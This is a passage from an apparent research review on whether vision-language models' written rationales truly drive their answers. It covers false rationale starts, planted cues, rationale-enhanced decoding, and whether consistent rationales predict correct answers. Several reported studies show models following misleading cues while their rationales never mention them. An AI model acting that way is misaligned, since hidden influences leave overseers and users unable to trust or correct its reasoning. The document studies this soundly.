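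Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, made a fairer comparison. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on rationales with and without points, using three random seeds for each version. These are some of the accuracies after reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Task | Text only | With points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountQA | Counting | 29.2% | 32.6% |
| FSC-147 | Counting | 6.7% | 8.8% |
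| V* | Fine detail | 87.6% | 89.8% |
| SpatialMQA | Spatial relations | 57.1% | 56.2% |
| MultihopSpatial | Spatial relations | 61.5% | 58.8% |
| VSR | Spatial relations | 78.9% | 73.3% |

The gains in counting and the losses on MultihopSpatial and VSR are statistically significant, while the differences on V* and SpatialMQA are not. The study found no significant gain on any of its nine spatial and perception benchmarks.

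One reason may be that models write coordinates without using them. Yan and colleagues replaced each coordinate with a random one as soon as the model wrote it, so that the model continued from the wrong location. For four existing open models, this changed accuracy by less than one point on two spatial benchmarks and V*, and by up to 3.2 points on CountQA. The result also casts doubt on the explanation in *iVGR* (2026) that models that write coordinates perform worse because those coordinates contain errors. If such errors were the main problem, making every coordinate wrong should have lowered accuracy more.

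Coordinates seem to help most when words cannot single out an object, such as one shape among dozens of identical ones. On a task of tracing tangled wires, models trained with coordinates scored 69.3%, while models trained with text alone scored 24.4%. When Yan and colleagues added labels to the images in this and two similar tasks, text-only reasoning did better on all three. Accurate regions can also help when they direct a separate reasoning stage. In *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 93.2% on V* with its own boxes and 93.7% with the correct ones, and both scores were higher than without boxes.

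All these results concern accuracy. Neither Zhang, Deng and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues measured whether a larger share of the model's statements about the image were true. Faithful GRPO did measure this, but it rewarded true statements as well as accurate boxes, so its results cannot show the effect of the boxes alone.

Yan and colleagues also tested current frontier models on BrickVision, a set of questions about piles of toy bricks that are hard to describe in words. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 26.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 15.5%. GPT-6 Astra answered only 25.2% of the questions about counting bricks in particular arrangements correctly, so it would probably be unreliable for checking another model's count.

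## Whether the answer depends on the rationale

A model can determine its answer from the image and then write a rationale to fit it. This can happen even when the rationale comes first, because the model processes the image and the question before writing anything. If that processing already favors the answer "four", the model may list four cups for that reason. The rationale and answer would then be consistent, although the rationale played no part in producing the answer.

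*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* makes the argument formal for driving models that describe the scene ($z_1$), justify a move ($z_2$) and name a maneuver ($z_3$) before acting. In a causally faithful model, each stage depends only on the one before it:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\, p(z_2 \mid z_1)\, p(z_3 \mid z_2)\, p(a \mid z_3)$$

Here $o$ is what the model observes and $a$ is the path it drives. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", such a model has to turn right, because the action has no other source of information. Every stage also has to agree with the previous one, so a perfect judge would always find the model consistent. But a model that always looks consistent may not work this way, because it could compute its path directly from the camera images and write three stages that happen to match.

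This definition is stricter than most work on VLMs requires. A VLM that uses the image again while answering would not meet it, even if the rationale also influenced the answer. Researchers can investigate a weaker condition, whether a different rationale would have led to a different answer, by changing the rationale, the prompt or the image.

### Suppressing the rationale or starting it wrongly

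Zhao and colleagues tried three changes to the text, keeping the image and question the same. The first suppresses the rationale by filling the space between the "think" tags with a remark that this should be the final answer, so the model has to answer immediately.

Across five open reasoning models and five spatial benchmarks, accuracy rose in 12 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. Only two changes exceeded 2.3 percentage points, and both were gains. On three more general benchmarks, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 4.2. The models also became less certain of their answers, even where their accuracy rose. A likely reason is that a rationale often ends by naming the answer, which leaves little doubt about what to write next.

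These models can evidently answer most spatial questions without a rationale. When they do write one, the answer might still depend on it, just as someone who can add two numbers mentally may rely on the sum once it is written down.

The second change starts the rationale with a false statement, such as "The image displays that there are three cups" for the kitchen table, and the model continues from there. Accuracy fell substantially, though adding "but I think" after the false statement recovered some of the loss.

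Two controls suggest that the models responded to the content of the added text, not just its presence. A neutral caption, "This is an image", made almost no difference, while an opening that supported the correct answer raised accuracy. Having to pick an option does not fully explain the models' errors either. When Zhao and colleagues offered "I'm not sure" as an extra option, the five models chose it after a false opening in only 0.7% to 8.4% of cases on average.

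The models responded differently to the false start. In one example, the opening places some yellow apples at the top of the picture. SpaceR continues the rationale and concludes that the apples are at the top, but then correctly answers "bottom right". Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker more often followed the false rationale to a wrong answer.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence on the ordinary prompt, measured as the probability it gave the correct option, predicts which questions it will get right after a false start. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, the score was 0.945 for SpaceR, 0.637 for Vision-R1 and 0.611 for VLAA-Thinker. They describe models like SpaceR as "stubborn experts", because the false text hardly affects their answers once they are confident based on the image.

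This resistance doesn't extend to every task. When the models had to draw a box around an object and their rationale began by placing it on the wrong side of the image, the overlap between their boxes and the correct ones fell by 80% for SpaceR and 22% for VLAA-Thinker. SpaceR's boxes moved in the suggested direction only 45% of the time, so the false start may have disrupted box placement more than it steered the boxes toward the wrong side.

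The third change puts a false caption before the question. Models were generally more consistent with this change than after a false start. They had usually accepted the caption and reasoned from it when they answered wrongly, and had mostly described the image as if the caption were not there when they answered correctly. In roughly 10% to 15% of responses, the answer was correct but the rationale did not support it. For example, ViGoRL-Spatial was given a caption claiming that some shelves were closer to the camera than some books, followed by a note that this could be wrong. It argued at length for the shelves in its rationale, then correctly answered "books".

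Closed models lost less accuracy and stayed more consistent, although Zhao and colleagues could only instruct them to begin with the false statement, not force them to. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to a photograph of four bananas whose caption said there were none. It counted four, noted the contradiction, treated the question as a logic puzzle and answered "0". The answer is wrong, but the rationale shows both the correct count and the decision to ignore it.

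### Should a model follow a bad rationale?

Suppose that the rationale for the kitchen table begins with "There are three cups". These are three ways in which the response could end:

| Rest of the rationale | Answer | Consistent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So the answer is three." | 3 | yes | no |
| "So the answer is three." | 4 | no | yes |
| "Wait, there is also a blue cup behind the teapot. That makes four." | 4 | yes | yes |

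Someone who needs only the answer would prefer the second response to the first, but a consistency measure ranks the first higher. A model can therefore lower its consistency score by disregarding errors in its rationale. When the rationale begins with a false statement, a high inconsistency rate may even be a sign that the model perceives the image accurately.

A model is easier to supervise through its rationales if its answers depend on them. Correcting "three" to "four" in the rationale should then also correct the answer. If the model ignores its rationale, a supervisor can't correct the answer this way, and can't use the rationale to spot mistakes the model makes when it answers directly.

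The third response is the best because it repairs the rationale. Vision-R1 sometimes did this. When told that a boat was far from some potted plants, it wrote "Wait, no", described the two as close together and answered correctly. But open models corrected themselves only occasionally, and some corrections relied on general knowledge, such as that kites usually fly high, rather than on the image. Even a successful repair doesn't prove that the answer depended on the rationale, because a model that was already going to answer "4" might have corrected the text to match.

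### Planted cues

Another kind of test adds a cue unrelated to the evidence and checks whether the rationale mentions it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) uses 100 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Each question has two versions, one with the cue pointing to the correct answer and one to the wrong answer. The text cues are a written hint, asterisks around an option, and the order of the options. The image cues are a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the left-right arrangement of the objects.

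They then looked at questions where the model's answer changed with the cue. GPT-4.1 sorted the rationales by whether each relied on the cue, mentioned but discarded it, or never mentioned it. Unlike a consistency check, this can expose a rationale that supports the answer but leaves out the cue that changed it.

Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, including Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, disclosed the cues much more often than the other models, whose rate was close to zero. Even these reasoning models disclosed image cues less often than text cues, and almost never mentioned the thicker box or the left-right arrangement. In tests of cues that occur naturally in photographs, all the models sometimes disclosed using the background to classify a bird as a water bird or a land bird, but none disclosed using gender to predict a celebrity's hair color. Balasubramanian and colleagues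 suggest that models mention the cues that seem reasonable to rely on.

Some rationales contained correct reasoning but ended with a conclusion that contradicted it. One describes a refrigerator as looking smaller and more distant than a door, then concludes that the refrigerator is "indeed closer". Such reversals were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so inconsistency can be a warning sign even when the rationale doesn't mention the cue. Image cues produced reversals less often, so a consistency check is weakest for these cues, which models are also the least likely to disclose.

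A model can also disclose a cue and still follow it. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 questions about colored polygons that it answered correctly without cues. When marks in the image indicated a wrong color, the model chose that color 44 times, and 40 of those responses never mentioned the marks. When a written suggestion of the same wrong color was added, it made the error 49 times, but only six responses mentioned neither cue.

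Of the 49 wrong responses, 35 mentioned only the written suggestion, three mentioned only the marks, and five mentioned both. A single score for whether a response discloses "a cue" would not show how rarely the model disclosed the marks.

Asking the model to state its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues didn't help much. On 40 of the polygon questions, silent errors fell from six to zero, but the model still chose the endorsed wrong color 39 times.

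The same study included smaller tests of three recent closed models, none of them its developer's strongest. Results varied a great deal by task. GPT-6 Luna followed misleading cues on 19 of 22 visual comparison questions, never mentioning them, but on none of 48 questions about recolored photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the cues on 20 of 42 polygon questions and acknowledged them every time. These samples are too small to rank the models, but they show that small open models are not the only ones that follow cues without mentioning them.

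### Can a rationale be faithful without mentioning a cue?

A rationale that doesn't mention a hint may still affect the answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues cite *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) for the point that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer through the rationale. Suppose a hint suggests "three" and makes the model overlook the blue cup. The model lists the three white cups and answers "3" because of that list. The rationale determined the answer, even though it doesn't explain why the blue cup is missing.

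This is a fair objection to treating causal faithfulness as only a matter of disclosure, because a model can use a rationale to reach its answer even if the rationale doesn't mention everything that shaped it. But the omission matters to the user, who can't know that a hint influenced what the model reported seeing.

One can find out which route a cue took by leaving it in place and changing only the rationale. Rahimiakbar and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 questions about recolored photographs. Every prompt contained misleading cues in both the image and the text. The researchers supplied different text before the answer and recorded which option the model then preferred.

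| Text before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The rationale it wrote with the misleading cues | 3 |
| The rationale it wrote without cues | 30 |
| Only the answer it gave without cues | 38 |
| The rationale it wrote without cues, minus the answer | 1 |

Removing the rationale written under the misleading cues changed only four of the 50 answers. For the other 46, the cues were enough to produce the same answer without a rationale, so they probably did not need one to affect the answer. When a rationale was present, the cues may still have influenced the answer both directly and through the rationale.

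The other rows make the tests that change rationales harder to interpret. Replacing the first rationale with the one written without cues corrected 27 answers and spoiled none. But stating the answer alone worked better, and the same rationale without the answer was nearly useless, so the model may have copied the conclusion rather than used the reasoning. The edited rationales kept mostly generic remarks about how to approach the question, though, so a detailed description of the image might have done better.

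The false starts used by Zhao and colleagues have the same ambiguity. "The image displays that there are three cups" is both a false observation and a suggested answer. A model that then answers "3" has responded to the text, but not necessarily to any reasoning in it.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also took the internal state of Qwen2.5-VL-7B just before it answered a polygon question and inserted it into a text-only prompt without the rationale. States from prompts with misleading marks raised the probability of the wrong option the marks endorsed by 38.5 points compared with states from prompts without them. In a small sample, this happened whether or not the rationale had mentioned the marks. The state therefore carries information about the answer the marks favor. The experiment doesn't show whether that information came through the rationale, because the model had already written the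 rationale when the state was taken.

### Editing the evidence that a rationale cites

If an answer rests on the evidence in its rationale, weakening that evidence in the image should make the model less confident. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) is among the studies that Zhao and colleagues cite for interventions of this general kind. Lee and colleagues applied the idea in their study of persuasive images:

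1. The model writes a rationale and judges whether an image is persuasive for a given message.
2. GPT-5 turns the rationale into an instruction for weakening the evidence it cites.
3. An image-editing model carries out the instruction.
4. The model judges the edited image, and the researchers compare its confidence in the original decision.

The change in confidence is

$$\Delta = \log P(\hat{y} \mid I, m) - \log P(\hat{y} \mid I', m)$$

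where $\hat{y}$ is the original decision, $m$ is the message, and $I$ and $I'$ are the original and edited images. Sensitivity is the share of cases in which $\Delta$ is positive. The table shows the effect of training on rationales written by larger models.

| Model | Consistency | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.0% → 99.1% | 82.1% → 70.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 97.2% → 98.2% | 75.4% → 66.5% |
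| Gemma-3-4B | 83.7% → 99.4% | 63.4% → 69.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.2% → 99.7% | 79.5% → 57.2% |
| Average | 90.3% → 99.1% | 75.1% → 65.7% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that average sensitivity was lower because the larger models' rationales mention many details, so the smaller models learned to cite some that hardly affect their decisions. They write that sensitivity was highest without training for all four models, but Gemma-3-4B's rose by 5.9 points with training.

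Much of the 9.4-point fall in the average may have occurred because the trained models were less affected by edits of any kind. Lee and colleagues also made random edits without reference to the rationale, and these lowered confidence in about 53% of cases before training and 47% after it. The gap between targeted and random edits therefore shrank only from about 22 points to 18. The results again varied widely between models, since the gap halved for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and more than tripled for Gemma-3-4B.

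Three people compared the original and edited images. By majority vote, they judged that only 74.9% of the edits had shifted persuasiveness in the intended direction. With a different image editor, the drop for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 5.4 points instead of 12.1.

Even high sensitivity would not show that the answer depends on the rationale. The test shows whether the decision depends on something in the image that the rationale mentions, but a model could use that part of the image directly and describe it in the rationale without ever using the description. The study does give a reason not to interpret a rise in consistency as a rise in causal faithfulness, because the two kinds of evidence moved in opposite directions for three of the four models.

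### Making the answer depend on the rationale

Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa, in *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*, try to force a model to use its rationale, without any further training. They first tested whether models use their rationales at all, by replacing each one with a rationale from an unrelated question. These are the accuracies of two open models on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs:

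| What the model receives with the question | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Image and its own rationale | 41.1% | 41.8% |
| Image and an unrelated rationale | 41.9% | 41.8% |
| Its own rationale only | 40.2% | 37.9% |
| An unrelated rationale only | 7.4% | 16.2% |

When the models were given the image, it made almost no difference to their answers whether the rationale was about the right photograph. Without the image, an unrelated rationale made their answers much worse, so the models can use a rationale when they have no image.

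This seems to conflict with the stress tests, in which one false sentence made the answers much worse. The models and training differ, but so does the kind of bad text. A rationale about another photograph rarely suggests an answer to the question, so the model can easily ignore it, whereas the false sentences in the stress tests supported one of the available options.

Rationale-enhanced decoding (RED) runs the model twice for every token of the answer, once with the image and once with the rationale in its place. It then multiplies the two probability distributions:

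$$\hat{p}(y_i) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, q) \; \times \; p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, t, q)^{\lambda}$$

Here $y_i$ is the next token, $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far, and $x$, $q$ and $t$ are the image, question and rationale. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the influence of the rationale. Yamaguchi and colleagues prove that this distribution is the best one for choosing tokens that are likely given the rationale, with a penalty of weight $1/\lambda$ for moving away from predictions based on the image. The proof does not show that doing so makes answers more accurate.

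Suppose the image alone gives "three" a probability of 0.6 and "four" 0.4, because the blue cup is hard to see. The rationale lists all four cups, and on its own gives "four" 0.9 and "three" 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the products are 0.06 for "three" and 0.36 for "four". Dividing by their sum gives "four" a probability of 0.86, and the model answers correctly.

RED outperformed ordinary reasoning in nearly all the tests. The largest gain on GQA was for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose accuracy rose from 46.7% with ordinary written rationales to 61.1% with RED. But the model scored 60.9% with no rationale, so RED mainly recovered the accuracy lost by writing one. On the mathematical questions in MathVista, RED also improved on answering without a rationale. The same model scored 64.7% without a rationale, 61.3% with an ordinary one and 70.6% with RED. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found gains on GQA for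 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

They then varied the quality of the rationales, this time using scene graphs as rationales. The table shows accuracy on GQA.

| Model | No rationale | RED, own rationale | RED, GPT-4's rationale | RED, unrelated rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.0% | 45.9% | 48.9% | 39.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.3% | 47.5% | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.9% | 61.9% | 63.1% | 41.7% |
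| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 65.2% | 65.9% | 67.9% | 58.7% |

Better rationales now improve the answers and unrelated ones make them worse, as expected if the answers depend on the rationales. With ordinary decoding, substituting an unrelated rationale changed accuracy by half a point or less for three of the models and raised it by five points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The answer depends only partly on the rationale. With RED, the image still contributes to every token in a way the rationale doesn't describe, so the answer can contradict the rationale. RED may also work partly by copying the rationale's conclusion. In one of the printed examples, the question is where a fire hydrant is, and the rationale ends with the statement that it is on the grass. Ordinary decoding gives "lower-left corner", while RED gives "grass".

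Because of this dependence, every model did worse with unrelated rationales than with no rationale (last column), and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 19 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test rationales that misdescribe the right image, which could be worse because they push toward a specific error. Suppose the image gives "four" a probability of 0.6 and "three" 0.4, but the rationale omits the blue cup and gives "three" 0.9 and "four" 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, RED gives "three" a probability of 0.86, turning a correct answer into a wrong one. RED cannot detect the mistake because it computes the rationale-based distribution without the image.

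## Whether a consistent answer is more likely to be correct

Someone who cannot verify an answer may still be able to check whether the rationale supports it. That check is useful only if consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones. Cao and colleagues provide the figures to test this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They sort its responses into consistent and correct ($CC$), consistent and wrong ($CW$), inconsistent and correct ($IC$), and inconsistent and wrong ($IW$). Two accuracies follow:

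$$\text{accuracy among consistent answers} = \frac{CC}{CC + CW}, \qquad \text{accuracy among inconsistent answers} = \frac{IC}{IC + IW}$$

On PuzzleVQA after answer-only GRPO, 62.55% of answers are correct and consistent with their rationales, 20.95% are consistent but wrong, 12.90% are inconsistent but correct, and 3.60% are inconsistent and wrong. Consistent answers are therefore correct 74.9% of the time, compared with 78.2% for inconsistent ones.

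Both accuracies tend to be higher for a more accurate model, which makes them awkward for comparing models or benchmarks. The likelihood ratio avoids this by comparing how often correct and wrong answers come with a consistent rationale:

$$LR = \frac{CC / (CC + IC)}{CW / (CW + IW)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that knowing an answer is consistent doesn't help predict whether it is correct. Multiplying the odds that an answer is correct by the ratio gives the odds after its rationale is found to be consistent. On PuzzleVQA, 82.9% of correct answers and 85.3% of wrong ones are consistent, so the ratio is 0.97 and the odds fall only slightly, from 3.07 to 2.99.

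The table gives the same calculation for all four-way results. The CORA rows are for models trained with a consistency reward. In the last row, that reward comes from GPT-4o-mini instead of CORA's classifier.

| Benchmark and training | Accuracy | Consistent | Right if consistent | Right if inconsistent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PuzzleVQA, answer-only | 75.5% | 83.5% | 74.9% | 78.2% | 0.97 |
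| PuzzleVQA, CORA | 76.4% | 96.2% | 76.5% | 75.0% | 1.00 |
| MathVision, answer-only | 10.6% | 39.3% | 23.1% | 2.4% | 2.55 |
| MathVision, CORA | 16.5% | 69.2% | 22.3% | 3.3% | 1.46 |
| CVBench, CORA | 78.2% | 91.2% | 79.2% | 68.1% | 1.06 |
| CVBench, GPT-4o-mini reward | 75.3% | 93.5% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 1.06 |

After answer-only training, inconsistent answers on PuzzleVQA are correct slightly more often than consistent ones, but only 330 responses are inconsistent and the difference is within sampling error. Consistency therefore does not help a user judge whether an answer there is correct. On MathVision, inconsistency appears to be a strong sign that an answer is wrong. Rejecting every inconsistent answer would discard 61% of the responses but only 45 of the 321 correct ones. The same rule on PuzzleVQA would discard 330 answers, of which 258 are correct.

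### Contradictions and missing conclusions

The difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from what "inconsistent" covers. The two MathVision inconsistency rates mentioned earlier, 15.8% and 60.7%, fit together if only the second includes responses in which the judge found no conclusion to compare. Cao and colleagues do not print the underlying counts, but these reproduce both sets of rates to the second decimal place:

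| Benchmark and training | Consistent | Contradictory | Nothing to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision, answer-only | 1,194 | 224 | 1,622 |
| MathVision, CORA | 2,104 | 190 | 746 |
| PuzzleVQA, answer-only | 1,670 | 325 | 5 |
| PuzzleVQA, CORA | 1,924 | 67 | 9 |

Nearly all inconsistent responses on PuzzleVQA contradict themselves, whereas most of those on MathVision never reach a conclusion. The inconsistent MathVision responses have an accuracy of 2.4%, far below what guessing would achieve on five-option questions like the examples Cao and colleagues give. Many of these responses may contain no usable answer, perhaps because the model reached a length limit. Cao and colleagues limited mathematical responses to 512 tokens during training.

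If this reconstruction is right, an actual contradiction is a weak sign that the answer is wrong on MathVision too. The published figures don't show how many of the 45 correct but inconsistent answers belong to each kind of inconsistency, but whatever the split, the likelihood ratio among responses that reached a conclusion must lie between 1.03 and 1.24. The ratio of 2.55 mostly reflects unfinished responses, which a user could often recognize without a judge.

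The judge's errors also pull the ratio toward 1, because they mix consistent and inconsistent responses. The relationship might be somewhat stronger with a perfect judge.

### What consistency training changes

CORA raised the share of consistent responses on MathVision from 39.3% to 69.2%, and overall accuracy from 10.6% to 16.5%. But consistent answers were no more likely to be correct than before. Their accuracy went from 23.1% to 22.3%.

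CORA produced 910 more consistent responses, and the number that were also correct rose by 194, or 21% of that increase, which is close to the accuracy consistent answers already had. Contradictions fell by only 34, while responses with nothing to compare fell by 876. Training seems mainly to have taught the model to finish its reasoning, and the finished responses were correct about as often as before.

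Cao and colleagues also report accuracy among consistent answers for all five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Overall accuracy | Accuracy among consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 77.8% → 78.2% | 80.5% → 80.0% |
| MathVision | 13.0% → 17.0% | 27.2% → 26.4% |
| MathVista | 67.9% → 69.3% | 74.8% → 73.2% |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1% → 76.6% | 74.9% → 76.6% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3% → 31.8% | 32.2% → 32.7% |

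Overall accuracy rose on every benchmark, but accuracy among consistent answers fell on three. (The MathVision figures are higher here than in the four-way results, so Cao and colleagues must have graded some answers differently. With CORA, 26.4% of 2,104 consistent answers would be more correct answers than the model gave in total.)

If almost every response is consistent, accuracy among consistent answers can hardly differ from overall accuracy, so consistency is inevitably less useful for judging whether an answer is correct. When Cao and colleagues added the consistency reward directly to the task reward, only 0.5% of MathVista responses were inconsistent. Accuracy among consistent answers was 70.5%, about four points lower than after answer-only training. A user who had learned to trust consistent rationales from the answer-only model would trust this one too much.

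### An earlier result from text-only models

Researchers used rationales to judge answers before reasoning VLMs existed. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested GPT-3 and three other text-only models on text passages. They checked whether each explanation was consistent with the answer and whether it was factual, meaning true to the passage. Factuality is the textual counterpart of groundedness.

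They report how often each property coincided with a correct answer. Combining these figures with their overall rates gives the following accuracies, each based on 250 questions. The synthetic questions require linking two facts in a passage, and Adversarial HotpotQA adds misleading paragraphs to similar questions.

| Model, questions and order | Consistent | Inconsistent | Factual | Not factual |
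|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, synthetic, explanation first | 71% | 35% | 67% | 35% |
| InstructGPT, synthetic, answer first | 56% | 25% | 93% | 14% |
| InstructGPT, Adversarial HotpotQA, explanation first | 67% | 14% | 76% | 6% |
| text-davinci-002, synthetic, explanation first | 92% | 54% | 92% | 19% |

Consistency helped predict whether an answer was correct in all four cases, though some of the inconsistent groups are very small. Factuality was usually a better predictor. Its advantage is greatest when the model answers before explaining, because it can then write an explanation that fits almost any answer.

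On the synthetic questions, Ye and Durrett also went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers in order and rejected each one whose explanation was not factual, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. On harder texts, they could only approximate factuality by measuring how many words the explanation shared with the source. Adding this measure to the model's probabilities raised accuracy from 65.4% to 68.5% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

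### Scoring rationales about an unseen image

Checking factuality is harder for a person who cannot see the image, such as a blind user asking about a photograph. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scores that could accompany a rationale for such users.

Visual fidelity measures how well the rationale is grounded in the image. GPT-4o turns the visual details in the rationale into yes-or-no questions, then answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

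Contrastiveness measures whether the rationale rules out the alternatives. GPT-4o first masks every mention of an answer option in the rationale, then turns each option into a statement, such as "The photo reflects noon." A separate entailment model estimates the probability that each statement follows from the masked rationale. The score is

$$S_{\text{contr}} = \frac{P(t' \Rightarrow h_0)}{\sum_j P(t' \Rightarrow h_j)}$$

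where $t'$ is the masked rationale, $h_j$ is the statement for option $j$, and $h_0$ is the one for the model's answer.

In one example, a model answers that a photograph shows noon, but the correct answer is afternoon. Its rationale mentions a clock and claims that the shadows place the sun at its peak, but omits the time on the clock. Only half of the visual details are accurate, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The entailment model gives "noon" a probability of 0.98 but also gives "afternoon" 0.72, so contrastiveness is 0.57. A measure based only on the support for "noon" would have scored this rationale 0.98.

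Contrastiveness can catch some omissions that visual fidelity misses, but probably not on counting questions. Suppose the options for the kitchen table question are "two", "three", "four" and "five", and the rationale is "Three white cups stand in front of the teapot. That makes three." Its visual details are true, so visual fidelity is perfect. Masking the options removes both uses of "three", so the entailment model has no basis for preferring any number. Contrastiveness would be about 0.25 whether the answer was right or wrong.

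### How the scores relate to correctness

He et al. tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. A-OKVQA requires everyday knowledge, VizWiz contains questions from blind people about their own photographs, and MMMU-Pro covers many academic subjects. On A-OKVQA and VizWiz, the models answered before writing their rationales.

They used two measures. Discriminability is the average score for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) treats the score as a confidence and measures how far it is from matching the share of correct answers. To compute it, researchers sort $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and average the gaps:

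$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Here acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in a bin. If a model is 90% confident in every answer but only 70% are right, its ECE is 0.2.

The next table shows averages over the three models. Simulatability is an existing measure of whether the rationale entails the model's answer once that answer is masked in the rationale. Of the scores in the table, it is the closest to consistency, although a rationale gets no credit for merely naming the answer.

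| Score | Discriminability, A-OKVQA | Discriminability, VizWiz | Discriminability, MMMU-Pro | Discriminability, all | ECE, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.347 |
| Visual fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.279 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.119 | 0.254 |
| Average of the two new scores | 0.187 | 0.051 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.197 |
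| Product of the two new scores | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.161 | 0.234 |

Overall, simulatability discriminates almost as well as visual fidelity, so a rationale's support for the answer carries some information about correctness in this setting. The product of the two new scores discriminates best, but part of its lead may come from a wider spread of values, because discriminability is a difference in averages, which increases as a score's range widens.

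The product's calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. Multiplying two numbers below 1 gives a number lower than either, which improves calibration when many answers are wrong. On MMMU-Pro, the product has an ECE of 0.182, against 0.501 for visual fidelity alone. On VizWiz the order reverses, with 0.337 for the product and 0.190 for visual fidelity.

Some of the poor results on VizWiz come from its answer key. For one photograph of tall buildings, GPT-4o answered "downtown Toronto" and supported this with a bank's logo, but the key accepts only general descriptions such as "city buildings". An annotator examined 20 GPT-4o answers that were marked wrong but had visual fidelity above 0.9, and found that 12 were valid.

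The model's own probability for its answer takes less compute to obtain than the product. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on A-OKVQA, it was also much better calibrated (ECE 0.046 versus 0.164), though the product had higher discriminability. On MMMU-Pro, the product was better on both measures. Rationale scores therefore seem most useful on difficult questions, where the model's own probability is a poor indicator of whether its answer is correct.

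Visual fidelity can separate right answers from wrong ones without GPT-4o as the checker. This matters because a user who needed GPT-4o to check a weaker model's rationales would do better to ask GPT-4o the question. When He and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the checker, average discriminability on A-OKVQA and VizWiz was 0.154, compared with 0.109 when GPT-4o was the checker. The score also separated Qwen's right and wrong answers when Qwen checked its own rationales. Agreement with two human experts was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.5 for visual fidelity and 0.4 for contrastiveness.

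### Whether the scores help people

He and colleagues then asked people to judge answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B without seeing the images. The questions included 100 from A-OKVQA and 100 from VizWiz, and half of the model's answers in each set were wrong. Each participant saw ten questions with the model's answer and rationale, and marked each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". Some participants also saw a score. Each version of the study had 30 participants per dataset, who earned a small bonus for each correct judgment and lost money for each wrong one.

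On A-OKVQA, showing people the product of the visual fidelity and contrastiveness scores raised the accuracy of their judgments by 11.1 percentage points over showing the rationale alone. They accepted wrong answers 15.4 points less often and rejected correct answers 5.3 points less often. Showing either score alone reduced mistaken acceptance by only about 2 to 4 points. The trends on VizWiz were similar. Random scores did not produce the same improvement, so the benefit did not come merely from seeing a number.

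People did about equally well when the same values were labeled "visual fidelity" as when they were labeled as general confidence in the explanation. Replacing the visual fidelity score with a list of which details had passed the check improved judgments further. A similar description of contrastiveness made judgments worse, possibly because a list of plausible alternatives is harder to interpret than a list of errors.

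In another test, which showed the same on-screen message for every score, differences in ECE explained about 60% of the variation in people's accuracy. That percentage is very uncertain because the test compared only a few scores.

These results are encouraging, but they come from an unusual situation. The accuracy figures exclude "unsure" responses, and half the answers participants saw were wrong, which is not true of real assistants. The participants were educated native English speakers recruited online, and He and colleagues leave testing with blind and low-vision people to future work. Everyday users would also have no bonus at stake and might read the scores less carefully.

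### How rationales affect confidence

Researchers can also measure a model's own confidence, either stated in its output or inferred from it. How rationales affect that confidence depends on the training and measurement methods.

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned text-only models, mainly LLaMA-2-7B, on 18 tasks. For each task they trained one model on answers alone and one on rationales followed by answers. They sampled ten responses per question and defined confidence as the share that gave the most common answer.

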